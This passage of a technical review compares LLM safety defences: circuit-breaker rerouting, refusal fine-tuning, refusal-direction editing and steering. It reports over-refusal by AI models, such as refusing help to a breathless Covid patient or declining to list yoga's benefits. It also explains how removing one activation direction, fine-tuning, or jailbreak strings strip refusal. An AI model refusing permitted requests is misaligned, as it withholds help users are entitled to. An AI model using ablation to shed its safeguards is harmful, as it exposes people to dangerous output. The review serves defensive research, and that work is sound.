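The largest drop on any single benchmark was about two points, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Another team, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), also found little loss of capability when they tested the released Llama model in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. Its GSM8K score was unchanged at 75.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 63.7% to 63.6%. However, tests adapted to the defence, including those by Schwinn and Geisler (2024) in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, indicate that the original evaluation overstated its robustness.

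The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, which is training the same models to refuse the same harmful requests. Apart from the original models, the only trained defence that Zou and colleagues tested against was R2D2, so their results don't show how rerouting compares with that training.

They did compare rerouting with a probe on the model's activations, trained on the same two datasets, that stopped any answer in which it flagged a token as harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it blocked about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model refused. Across plain requests and four attacks, the better of two probes cut Llama's average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the probe cut the rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, and rerouting cut it to 11.2%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, which made its test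 easier. Even so, much of the protection seems to come from checking activations throughout the answer, which doesn't require rerouting them.

### Rerouting and refusal training on similar data

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, compared four kinds of training on three models as defences against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. The four were supervised fine-tuning on refusals, preference optimisation, gradient ascent and rerouting. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely, with extra loss terms to preserve safe answers and general performance.

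The over-refusal tests were XSTest, OR-Bench and two similar sets of harmless prompts, OKTest and PHTest. The capability tests were MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, in which a model writes short computer programs. The table averages the results over three multi-turn attacks and the four over-refusal tests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused, four tests | OR-Bench refused | GSM8K | HumanEval |
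|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 37.2% | 22.0% | 76.2% | 54.3% |
| | Preference optimisation | 12.2% | 26.7% | 17.3% | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| | Gradient ascent | 17.3% | 18.6% | 13.3% | 77.9% | 62.2% |
| | Rerouting | 9.0% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 78.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 59.2% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
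| | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 46.7% | 29.3% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| | Preference optimisation | 24.7% | 22.8% | 11.7% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| | Gradient ascent | 23.7% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| | Rerouting | 11.0% | 31.1% | 34.0% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 53.2% | 12.1% | 4.3% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% | 41.6% | 27.4% |
| | Preference optimisation | 30.5% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 34.8% |
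| | Gradient ascent | 14.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 45.6% | 34.8% |
| | Rerouting | 12.8% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 46.6% | 33.5% |

The Llama results allow the cleanest comparison, because supervised fine-tuning and rerouting ended with almost the same attack success rate. Rerouting kept nearly all of the model's ability in mathematics and coding, while fine-tuning lost three points on GSM8K and five on HumanEval. But the two methods caused similar over-refusal, at 35% and 37% on average, and rerouting was much worse on OR-Bench. On Mistral, they again caused nearly equal over-refusal, though rerouting stopped more attacks. Rerouting clearly caused less over-refusal than fine-tuning only on Qwen, and even there it did worse on OR-Bench. In these results, rerouting preserved more capability but had no consistent advantage in over-refusal.

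All four methods drew on the same collection of multi-turn conversations, but rerouting also used the harmful examples from the original circuit breaker set. Lu and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, 25 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for gradient ascent and 50 times higher than for preference optimisation. That choice may explain some of the damage from fine-tuning. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning lowered GSM8K by only 0.3 points and didn't reduce the HumanEval score, although it stopped fewer attacks than rerouting did.

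Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with other training data in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's MT-Bench score from 7.84 to 6.88 and Mistral's from 7.72 to 5.98, while their own rerouted versions scored 7.74 and 7.58. Rerouting has therefore preserved capability better in two separate sets of experiments.

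The retain loss may explain this advantage. Both teams included UltraChat conversations in supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned to imitate answers they hadn't generated. Rerouting can use the same conversations, but its retain loss compares the model only with its earlier version. The advantage would then come from the training recipe, not from location.

Refusal training can also look far worse than it needs to if a developer leaves harmless text out of the training data. *Circuit-Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (*C-ΔΘ*, 2026) reports results for six models fine-tuned only on refusals, across five categories of harm. The models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones, so almost any method would compare well with this baseline.

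### Does working on activations protect capability?

Working on activations does not seem to fully explain why rerouting preserves capability. Methods that work on text do not consistently do worse, and other methods that work on activations do not consistently do well.

Gradient ascent, which acts only on the model's output text, had about the same attack success rate on Mistral as rerouting, and the trained model's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval were no lower than the original's. It caused severe over-refusal, but its results show that a developer can suppress harmful answers through the output alone without making the model worse at mathematics or coding, provided the training also protects general performance.

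RepBend, Yousefpour and colleagues' method, works on activations as rerouting does. One difference is that its loss keeps falling as harmful activations move further from where they began, whereas the rerouting loss stops falling once they are at a right angle to their original direction. In the two-dimensional example, moving from (4, −3) to (40, −30) lowers RepBend's loss but not the rerouting loss. When Simko and colleagues tested the released RepBend version of Llama, its score had fallen from 75% to 49% on GSM8K and from 46% to 2% on a test of truthful written answers.

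Yousefpour and colleagues report a much smaller drop on GSM8K for the same kind of model, from 74.5% to 73.0%. The original model scored about the same in both tests, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. The prompt format might, since an unfamiliar format could trigger RepBend's defence against harmful requests. Simko and colleagues give examples where the model doesn't answer the question at all, which fits a misfiring defence at least as well as a loss of arithmetic ability.

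Even within rerouting, the choice of target affects how much general ability the model loses. Zou and colleagues tried pushing Mistral's harmful activations towards a fixed random vector instead of at a right angle to their original direction. Average attack success fell to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the standard loss, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 7.5 to 7.1. Both versions work on activations, so the choice between activations and text can't explain the difference.

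Yousefpour and colleagues also varied the layers at which RepBend pushes harmful activations away, which tests location more directly. On Mistral, the later layers were the best location for safety, with the lowest attack success, but the team found that using them required more tuning to keep general capability high.

### Why rerouted models refuse borderline requests

Lu and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to an imprecise boundary. They plotted Llama's layer 10 activations in two dimensions after each kind of training. The activations for borderline requests, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, lay among those for harmful requests. Training that disrupts the harmful activations would also disrupt the borderline ones nearby, as the quarter-turn does in the example above. Simko and colleagues similarly point out that the rerouting loss has no term that separates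 harmless activations from harmful ones.

The plots are weak evidence by themselves. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances, and a plot of one layer cannot show whether another layer separates the requests better. The results of Lu and colleagues' attempt to fix the boundary are stronger evidence.

They made two changes. They took borderline prompts from OR-Bench's large collection, removed any that overlapped with the test, had GPT-4o write helpful answers and added these examples to the retain set. They also added a separation loss:

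L_separate = ReLU(cos(r′, b))

Here r′ is the new activation for a refusal of a harmful request, and b is the original activation for a borderline request with a helpful answer. The loss pushes r′ and b towards a right angle. It uses refusals because most rerouted harmful activations end up close to refusal activations when the retain set includes refusals. The full method, X-Boundary, adds this loss to the two rerouting losses.

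Lu and colleagues then added the ingredients one at a time. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with attack success again averaged over three attacks.

| Training | Attack success | OR-Bench refused | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Rerouting on single-message harmful data | 19.8% | 14.3% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
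| With multi-turn harmful data added | 9.0% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| With borderline examples added | 8.5% | 11.7% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 35.3% |
| With the separation loss added | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 28.7% |

Most of the over-refusal appeared when the team added multi-turn harmful data, and much of it disappeared when they added borderline examples, while the layers where they applied the rerouting loss stayed the same. This pattern fits a problem caused by the data and is hard to explain if refusal was simply in the wrong layer. It also counts against real overlap between borderline and harmful requests as the explanation for most of the OR-Bench refusals. If the model had been unable to tell the two apart, 500 examples could not have restored the original refusal rate with almost no loss of protection.

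However, the OR-Bench result overstates how well the fix works, because the added examples came from the same source as the test. On XSTest, which is a better guide, the borderline examples reduced refusals from 23.6% to 14.0%, and the separation loss reduced them to 8.4%. On PHTest, the final model still refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original.

The separation loss had a larger effect on Mistral. Adding only the borderline examples raised the success rate of one attack from 11.5% to 30%, and the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%. X-Boundary cut OR-Bench refusals from 55% to 10% on Mistral and from 34% to 5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but attack success was two to three percentage points higher on average than under plain rerouting. The separation loss also acts on activations, so internal representations may still matter. The results suggest that the model can learn a better feature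 at the same layers when it is trained to.

Yousefpour and colleagues provide further evidence that the data matters. They tested models on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The original Llama answered 92.0% of these, and the released rerouted version answered 52.4%. When they applied rerouting themselves with different data and settings, their model answered 89.2%. On average, attacks succeeded against it 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the released model. Some of their training data came from the same collection as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests. Still, much of the released model's over-refusal was not inherent in rerouting.

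In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) still treat circuit breaking as a state-of-the-art defence, but they adjust it. They add a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text, partly to limit over-refusal. They also penalise the probability of harmful text directly, because a model might otherwise learn to shift its activations without becoming much less likely to write the harmful answer.

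### How the choice of test changes the answer

Zou and colleagues checked for over-refusal using 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose by only 1.4 percentage points on Mistral and 4 on Llama. But when independent testers ran the released Llama model on a sample from OR-Bench, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%.

The same testers also repeated the WildChat measurement on 200 requests and found that refusals rose from 5.5% to 9%, close to the original result. Both findings about the model therefore seem sound, and the difference comes from the prompts. The choice of test can reverse a ranking, since Claude 3 Opus refused more than the rerouted Llama on the WildChat sample (20% against 9%) but less on the OR-Bench sample (9% against 38.5%). Many of the differences between models on WildChat had little to do with danger. Claude,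 for instance, declined to write about copyrighted characters, and the grader sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal.

The OR-Bench refusals are more informative about what rerouting did to the model. The rerouted model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Mentioning a drug dealer or explosives could also cause a refusal. The model wasn't only matching words, since it also refused harmful requests with no obvious warning signs. But it had become much more sensitive to the topic of a request relative to its purpose.

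XSTest should have revealed some of this, but Zou and colleagues had put it in the retain set, so the released Llama model had trained on the prompts that researchers would normally use to test the model. When Yousefpour and colleagues ran XSTest, the model's score had risen slightly, from 85.1% to 85.8%, even though it had stopped answering nearly half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

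How much this matters to users depends on how often they send borderline requests. Suppose 1% of traffic is borderline and refusals of those requests rise from 8% to 36%, as they did for Llama in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. The overall refusal rate then rises by 0.28 percentage points (0.01 × 28), which a test on 500 ordinary requests would probably miss.

The four-point rise on WildChat is much larger than that. Borderline requests alone could explain it only if they made up about one request in seven, so the rerouted model may also have failed on some ordinary ones. The way Zou and colleagues counted refusals may have contributed too, because they searched for stock refusal phrases from the original models but also counted text that looked like gibberish from the rerouted ones.

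A general chat service might accept a 0.28-point rise in its refusal rate to stop most jailbreaks. But for a security team whose requests are borderline a third of the time, the refusal rate would rise by more than nine points.

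## Why does editing the refusal direction cost so little?

Rerouting takes some training, and its side effects depend heavily on the training data. A simpler intervention removes a single direction from a model's activations and needs no training. The model then stops refusing most harmful requests but scores almost the same as before on most benchmarks. If ease and small side effects were signs that an intervention targeted the right place, this would be the clearest case.

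### The direction and its effects

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the residual stream over each set, at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean(x on harmful instructions) − mean(x on harmless instructions)

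They used token positions just after the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun its answer. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, they remove the direction from an activation x by subtracting the part of x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

They do this at every layer and token position. To strengthen refusal, they add r to the activations at a single layer, so that x′ = x + r.

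Removing the direction suppressed refusal in all 13 models tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from refusing 95% of a set of harmful requests to refusing 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The refusal direction seems to predate safety training. In the four cases that Arditi and colleagues checked, the base model already expressed the direction strongly on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones. Safety training apparently connected refusal to an existing feature instead of building a new one. It is unclear what that feature represents, but it could be something like danger. Other researchers have separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal.

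### The effect on each benchmark

Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks with and without the direction. The table averages the changes, in percentage points, over all 13 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
| HellaSwag (400-question sample) | Common sense | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama-3 8B) |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
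| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

Editing the refusal direction does little damage to capabilities on average, but it does more to some models. Excluding TruthfulQA, only Qwen 7B (on MMLU and GSM8K) and Yi 34B (on MMLU and WinoGrande) had drops too large to attribute to chance. Qwen 7B's drop on GSM8K is larger than any that supervised fine-tuning on refusals caused on that test in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

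TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a careful answer resembles a refusal in some ways. When a question assumed that the government was hiding alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B corrected the assumption, while the edited model accepted it and suggested reasons for the secrecy. The refusal direction therefore also seems to make a model more willing to challenge a false premise.

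### What a low cost measures

Removing a direction can leave most abilities intact because it changes only the features that overlap with that direction. Suppose activations have three numbers and r̂ = (0, 0, 1). The activation (3, −1, 4) has a component of 4 along r̂, so removing the direction turns it into (3, −1, 0). A harmless feature along (1, 0, 0) does not change. But a harmless feature along (0, 0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.6, 0), and its squared length falls from 1 to 0.36, a loss of 64%.

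Removing r̂ reduces a feature's squared length by a share equal to the squared cosine between the two. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the squared cosines between r̂ and any full set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly chosen direction loses 1/4,096 of its squared length on average, or about 0.02%. The drop in performance from removing a direction therefore measures its overlap with features that other tasks need. Most directions overlap very little with any given feature, so we should expect a small drop whether or not refusal is in a good place.

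*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) compares the effects of removing the refusal direction and removing a random direction in six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points in five models and lowered the score of the sixth, Qwen3-32B, by 2.1 points. Removing a random direction changed no score by more than 0.6 points. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the refusal direction is special.

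The same experiments also found an impairment that MMLU did not detect. The researchers forced models to begin some answers with text they would not have chosen, then asked whether the models had meant to say it. Llama-3.1-8B originally said yes for 56% of its own answers and 29% of the forced ones. Without the refusal direction, it said yes for 61% of both. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap, from 28 points to 11 on average. A small overlap doesn't guarantee a small effect on every behaviour, since later layers can amplify a slight change.

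Editing r also has small side effects partly because of how Arditi and colleagues chose it. They computed a candidate at many layers and token positions, and discarded any whose removal changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) examined the candidates for several models and found that most had large side effects, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family. For Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found no candidate with small side effects, and the one they used disrupted much harmless behaviour along with refusal.

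If the damage depends on overlap, removing a direction with less overlap should do less damage, even at the same layer. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this, in effect, by replacing the difference in means with a direction optimised to control refusal while changing the model's answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. Across seven models, removing the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the optimised direction. The layer was the same, so a bad choice of layer can't explain the difference. Some of the original loss therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

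The damage from an edit also depends on how a developer uses the direction. Arditi and colleagues tried subtracting r from every activation at one layer, which suppressed refusal about as well as projection did. Suppose r = (0, 0, 4). Subtracting it takes the harmful activation (3, −1, 4) to (3, −1, 0), just as projection does. But it takes a harmless activation of (3, −1, 0.5) to (3, −1, −3.5), far from anything the model normally computes, while projection moves that activation by only 0.5. Averaged over the 13 models, the loss on text written by the original model was 0.19 before editing, 0.21 after projection and 0.50 after subtraction, where a lower loss means better prediction. Subtraction raised the loss more, although it used the same direction and acted at fewer layers.

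### Why removing refusal is easier than patching a jailbreak

An edit that removes refusal can treat every request alike. The model already answers most harmless requests, so making it answer everything changes little about how it handles them, and capability benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmless requests. A jailbreak patch, however, must make the model refuse a disguised harmful request while still answering harmless ones, which requires telling them apart.

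Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction r̂ is above 3. A plain harmful request scores 4, a borderline request 2, the same harmful request inside a jailbreak 1.5, and an ordinary question 0. Removing the direction sets all four scores to 0, and the model answers everything. A developer could instead add a fixed amount to every score, but making the model refuse the jailbreak takes more than 1.5. That raises the borderline request above 3.5, so the model refuses it too. Adding the same amount to every score never changes their order, so no amount will make the model refuse this jailbreak and still answer the borderline request.

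Real models are less tidy, but jailbreaks can produce this kind of overlap. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string that works as a jailbreak. The activations then expressed the refusal direction about as weakly as they did for harmless instructions. The attention heads that normally write to this direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added string. A stronger push along r would raise the scores of both the disguised requests and the harmless ones. This evidence comes from one string and one small model.

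Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed the same problem with many directions. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then added each one to three models and tested them on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma 2 9B, at the reported strength, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on prompts the model should refuse and 93% on prompts it should answer. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. The strength was close to the maximum useful level, but weaker steering also raised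 both rates together.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove refusal with little damage to the model. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful answers, it stopped refusing, and its prediction loss on its own text rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Projecting the refusal direction out of the activations raised the loss to 0.21, and subtracting the direction raised it to 0.44, so fine-tuning did less damage than subtraction. These interventions seem to do little damage mainly because removing refusal doesn't require distinguishing between requests. Removing refusal also provides no resistance to jailbreaks, so these results cannot support the claim that internal interventions resist jailbreaks with less damage than training does.

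### Strengthening refusal

Adding the refusal direction is a fairer comparison with a patch than removing it. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added the direction to Llama-2-7B at several strengths. The model became safer, but it also refused more borderline requests, scored lower on MMLU and ARC, and became worse at predicting ordinary text. But its TruthfulQA score rose, at one setting from 45.3 to 64.6, because the model declined more questions and the test favours caution. Removing the direction has the opposite effect and lowers TruthfulQA scores.

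*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), a much newer study, tests strengthening in more detail. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They based a second, similar collection on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical content. They then trained a small add-on for each collection and subtracted the second from the first to cancel out changes that came only from the documents' style. Neither collection contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

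The add-ons came in two forms. One is a small change to the weights. The other acts on activations, adding a vector v whose strength depends on the activation h:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

Training determines w, b and v, and the developer can adjust α while the model runs. The add-on has no effect when w · h + b is negative. Unlike a fixed vector, it can push a harmful request further than a harmless one, so in principle it can change the order of their scores.

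The table compares both forms with adding the plain refusal direction to Qwen3.5-4B. Entries are changes in percentage points, averaged over three training runs for the adapters.

| Measure | Refusal direction | Adapter on activations | Adapter on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of four single-message attacks | −24 | −23 | −31 |
| Success of two multi-turn attacks | −8 | −30 | −30 |
| Refusals on XSTest | +10 | +21 | +19 |
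| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | −1.9 | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| BFCL (tool use) | −0.9 | −13.1 | −14.3 |

Editing the refusal direction barely reduced capability, but it was a poor defence against multi-turn attacks, whose success rate fell only from 97% to about 90%. Lowet and Kurzeja report that the edit and both adapters also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench. The unmodified model already refused 76% of the OR-Bench prompts, which limited how much further that rate could rise. On XSTest, individual adapter runs increased refusals by 7 to 35 points.

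The adapters stopped many more of the multi-turn attacks. Losses on MMLU and GSM8K were small, but the adapter on weights cut the model's coding score from 46% to about 25%. A method can therefore barely lower a model's score on school mathematics and still make it much worse at coding, which people now use agents for.

Some of this damage is unrelated to safety. The activation add-on trained only on the careful-work handbook lowered the tool-use score by 33 points, more than the finished adapter did, and subtracting this add-on recovered part of the loss. Training on a large collection of another model's writing was apparently enough to disrupt tool use, which fits the training-recipe explanation well.

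The results also give some support to misplacement. The activation adapter's directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and on multi-turn attacks the weight adapter gave a better trade-off between defence and over-refusal at every strength tested. Useful safety features may therefore exist away from the direction that ordinary refusal uses. But random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and the adapters differ from plain steering in their data, their training and the number of layers they change, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of location.

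### Removing only the false refusals

A related edit tries to reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe. Wang and colleagues computed a second direction, w, by taking the mean activation on borderline requests that a model wrongly refused and subtracting the mean on ordinary harmless ones. Removing w from Llama-2-7B raised the share of test prompts the model answered in the hard part of OR-Bench from 15% to 100%. But the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 2% to 46%, because w overlapped with the refusal direction.

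The team therefore took the overlap out of w before using it:

w′ = w − r̂(r̂ · w)

In the three-dimensional example, suppose w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing w from the harmful activation (3, −1, 4) gives (3, −2.56, 1.92), which cuts the component along r̂ from 4 to 1.92 and could stop the refusal. Taking out w's overlap with r̂ leaves w′ = (0, 0.6, 0). Removing the direction of w′ instead gives (3, 0, 4), which keeps the component along r̂ at 4.

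With w′ removed, Llama-2-7B answered 66% of the OR-Bench prompts and 3% of the harmful ones. The other four models improved by 13 to 26 points on OR-Bench, and capability scores changed by at most about one point. Improvements on other tests were often smaller, partly because w came from OR-Bench prompts. On a hard subset of XSTest, Llama-2-7B answered 42% of prompts, up from 14%, but Gemma 7B barely changed.

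This is better evidence for misplacement than the removal of refusal as a whole. Some of Llama-2-7B's refusals depended on a feature that the model did not need for refusing plain harmful requests, and removing that feature required no retraining. The result also counts against real overlap as the explanation for most of those refusals, since the model could evidently separate many of the borderline requests from the harmful ones. However, Wang and colleagues tested safety on direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks, so the removed feature may have helped to stop some disguised requests.

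Some overlap remained, and Llama-2-7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking even with w′ removed. Subtracting only part of the overlap loosened the edit. When 80% was subtracted, the model answered with warnings, and at 60% it gave plain instructions. Loosening the edit also made the models answer harmful requests more often, though Llama-2-13B was much less affected than the others.

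### Is one direction enough?

Removing one direction can suppress refusal even if the model uses several. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of directions that all control it. They describe these sets as cones. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, a cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

For instance, if (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the edges of a cone, then (0, 0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and should also control refusal. Such cones, with up to five dimensions, appeared in every model tested, although control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

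Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one often weakened the expression of the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. The researchers therefore searched for directions where removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, and each had some control over refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals. All the directions came from training towards the same example answers, so they may be less distinct than they appear.

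Joad and colleagues similarly found a common core with specialised parts. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds turned 81%. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from several datasets, which may be one reason their single direction worked so broadly. It still did not capture everything. With it removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 80% of requests on one benchmark, but to only 23% when its standard safety instructions were in the prompt.

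Having several refusal directions makes it harder for a developer to strengthen refusal with a patch, because an attacker can suppress one direction while the patch pushes along another. But it also lets the developer choose a better direction to strengthen. In tests on XSTest, the optimised directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found led models to refuse more harmful requests at any given level of over-refusal than the usual estimate, the difference in means, did. Both kinds of direction came from the same layer, which suggests that the usual estimate is a poor feature to strengthen even when the layer is suitable.

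Models that write out a chain of thought before answering add another complication. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests no longer refused |
|---|---|---|
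| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning helped maintain the refusal against steering, and the rewritten reasoning kept about half of the steering's effect after the steering stopped. So the text this model has already written partly controls whether it refuses. Editing activations during the final answer can miss that influence, whichever layer is edited. The study covers one fairly small model and doesn't identify which reasoning steps mattered. It also didn't measure capability loss, so we don't know whether strengthening refusal through the reasoning would reduce capabilities less than strengthening it through a fixed direction.

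## Do models recognise harm separately from deciding to refuse?

The refusal direction controls whether a model declines, but the model may represent harm elsewhere. If so, a jailbreak could suppress refusal and leave the harm signal intact, and a developer could build a patch on that signal instead of strengthening refusal. Separate signals would be the most direct evidence for misplacement, but only if the harm signal also survives jailbreaks and distinguishes harmful requests from borderline ones better than the refusal signal does.

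### Harm and refusal at neighbouring tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because the chat template adds closing tokens. They chose these positions because models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

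At each position, they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the activations for the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, requests grouped instead by whether the model refused them. So when the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations a few tokens earlier had still represented the request as harmless.

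The later position might encode a mistaken judgement of harm rather than refusal, since either would produce the same clusters. The researchers therefore computed a harm direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2 the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse.

To separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmful request was an agreeable word. The table shows the pattern they report.

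| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harm direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harm direction reversed | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | No |

The harm direction can't simply be promoting refusal words, because here it produced "Certainly". In the last row, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means that the request is safe. If that direction encoded harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

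Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on jailbreaks that used added strings, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of the jailbreaks. The clearest figures are for persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2. Latent Guard, a detector the team built to classify requests by their harm signal, correctly classified 75% of these prompts, compared with 17.8% for the separate filter Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

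A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more requests of every kind. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which tests Latent Guard among other monitors, concludes that they do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. If that is right, the harm signal may be separate from refusal without being any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and basing refusal on it would not reduce the cost of patching.

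### What safety training adds

A model may learn to recognise harm well before its safety training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat-trained versions. They examined what each attention and MLP step adds to the residual stream. A linear probe tested whether the addition distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A second measure tested whether it moves the model towards refusing:

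score(h) = log Σ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z is the score the model would give each possible next token if it predicted directly from the activation h. The first sum covers tokens typical of refusals, and the second those typical of compliance. An attention or MLP step contributes to refusal if it raises the overall score.

The base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, most clearly in the early attention layers, and chat training did not consistently improve this. But in all 18 pairs, chat training increased the MLP layers' contribution to refusing harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The median share of the positive contributions coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. This is consistent with training attaching refusal near the output and leaving recognition unchanged.

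The increase in strength is better established than the shift to later layers. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models the same input and measured at the same position, the increase remained, but the pattern across layers varied between models.

A late refusal step is also not necessarily misplaced, since a model has to select its words at the end. Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are connected. Altering the early attention outputs changed the refusal score, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change. The cost of a patch depends on how much of the model's information about harm reaches the refusal step.

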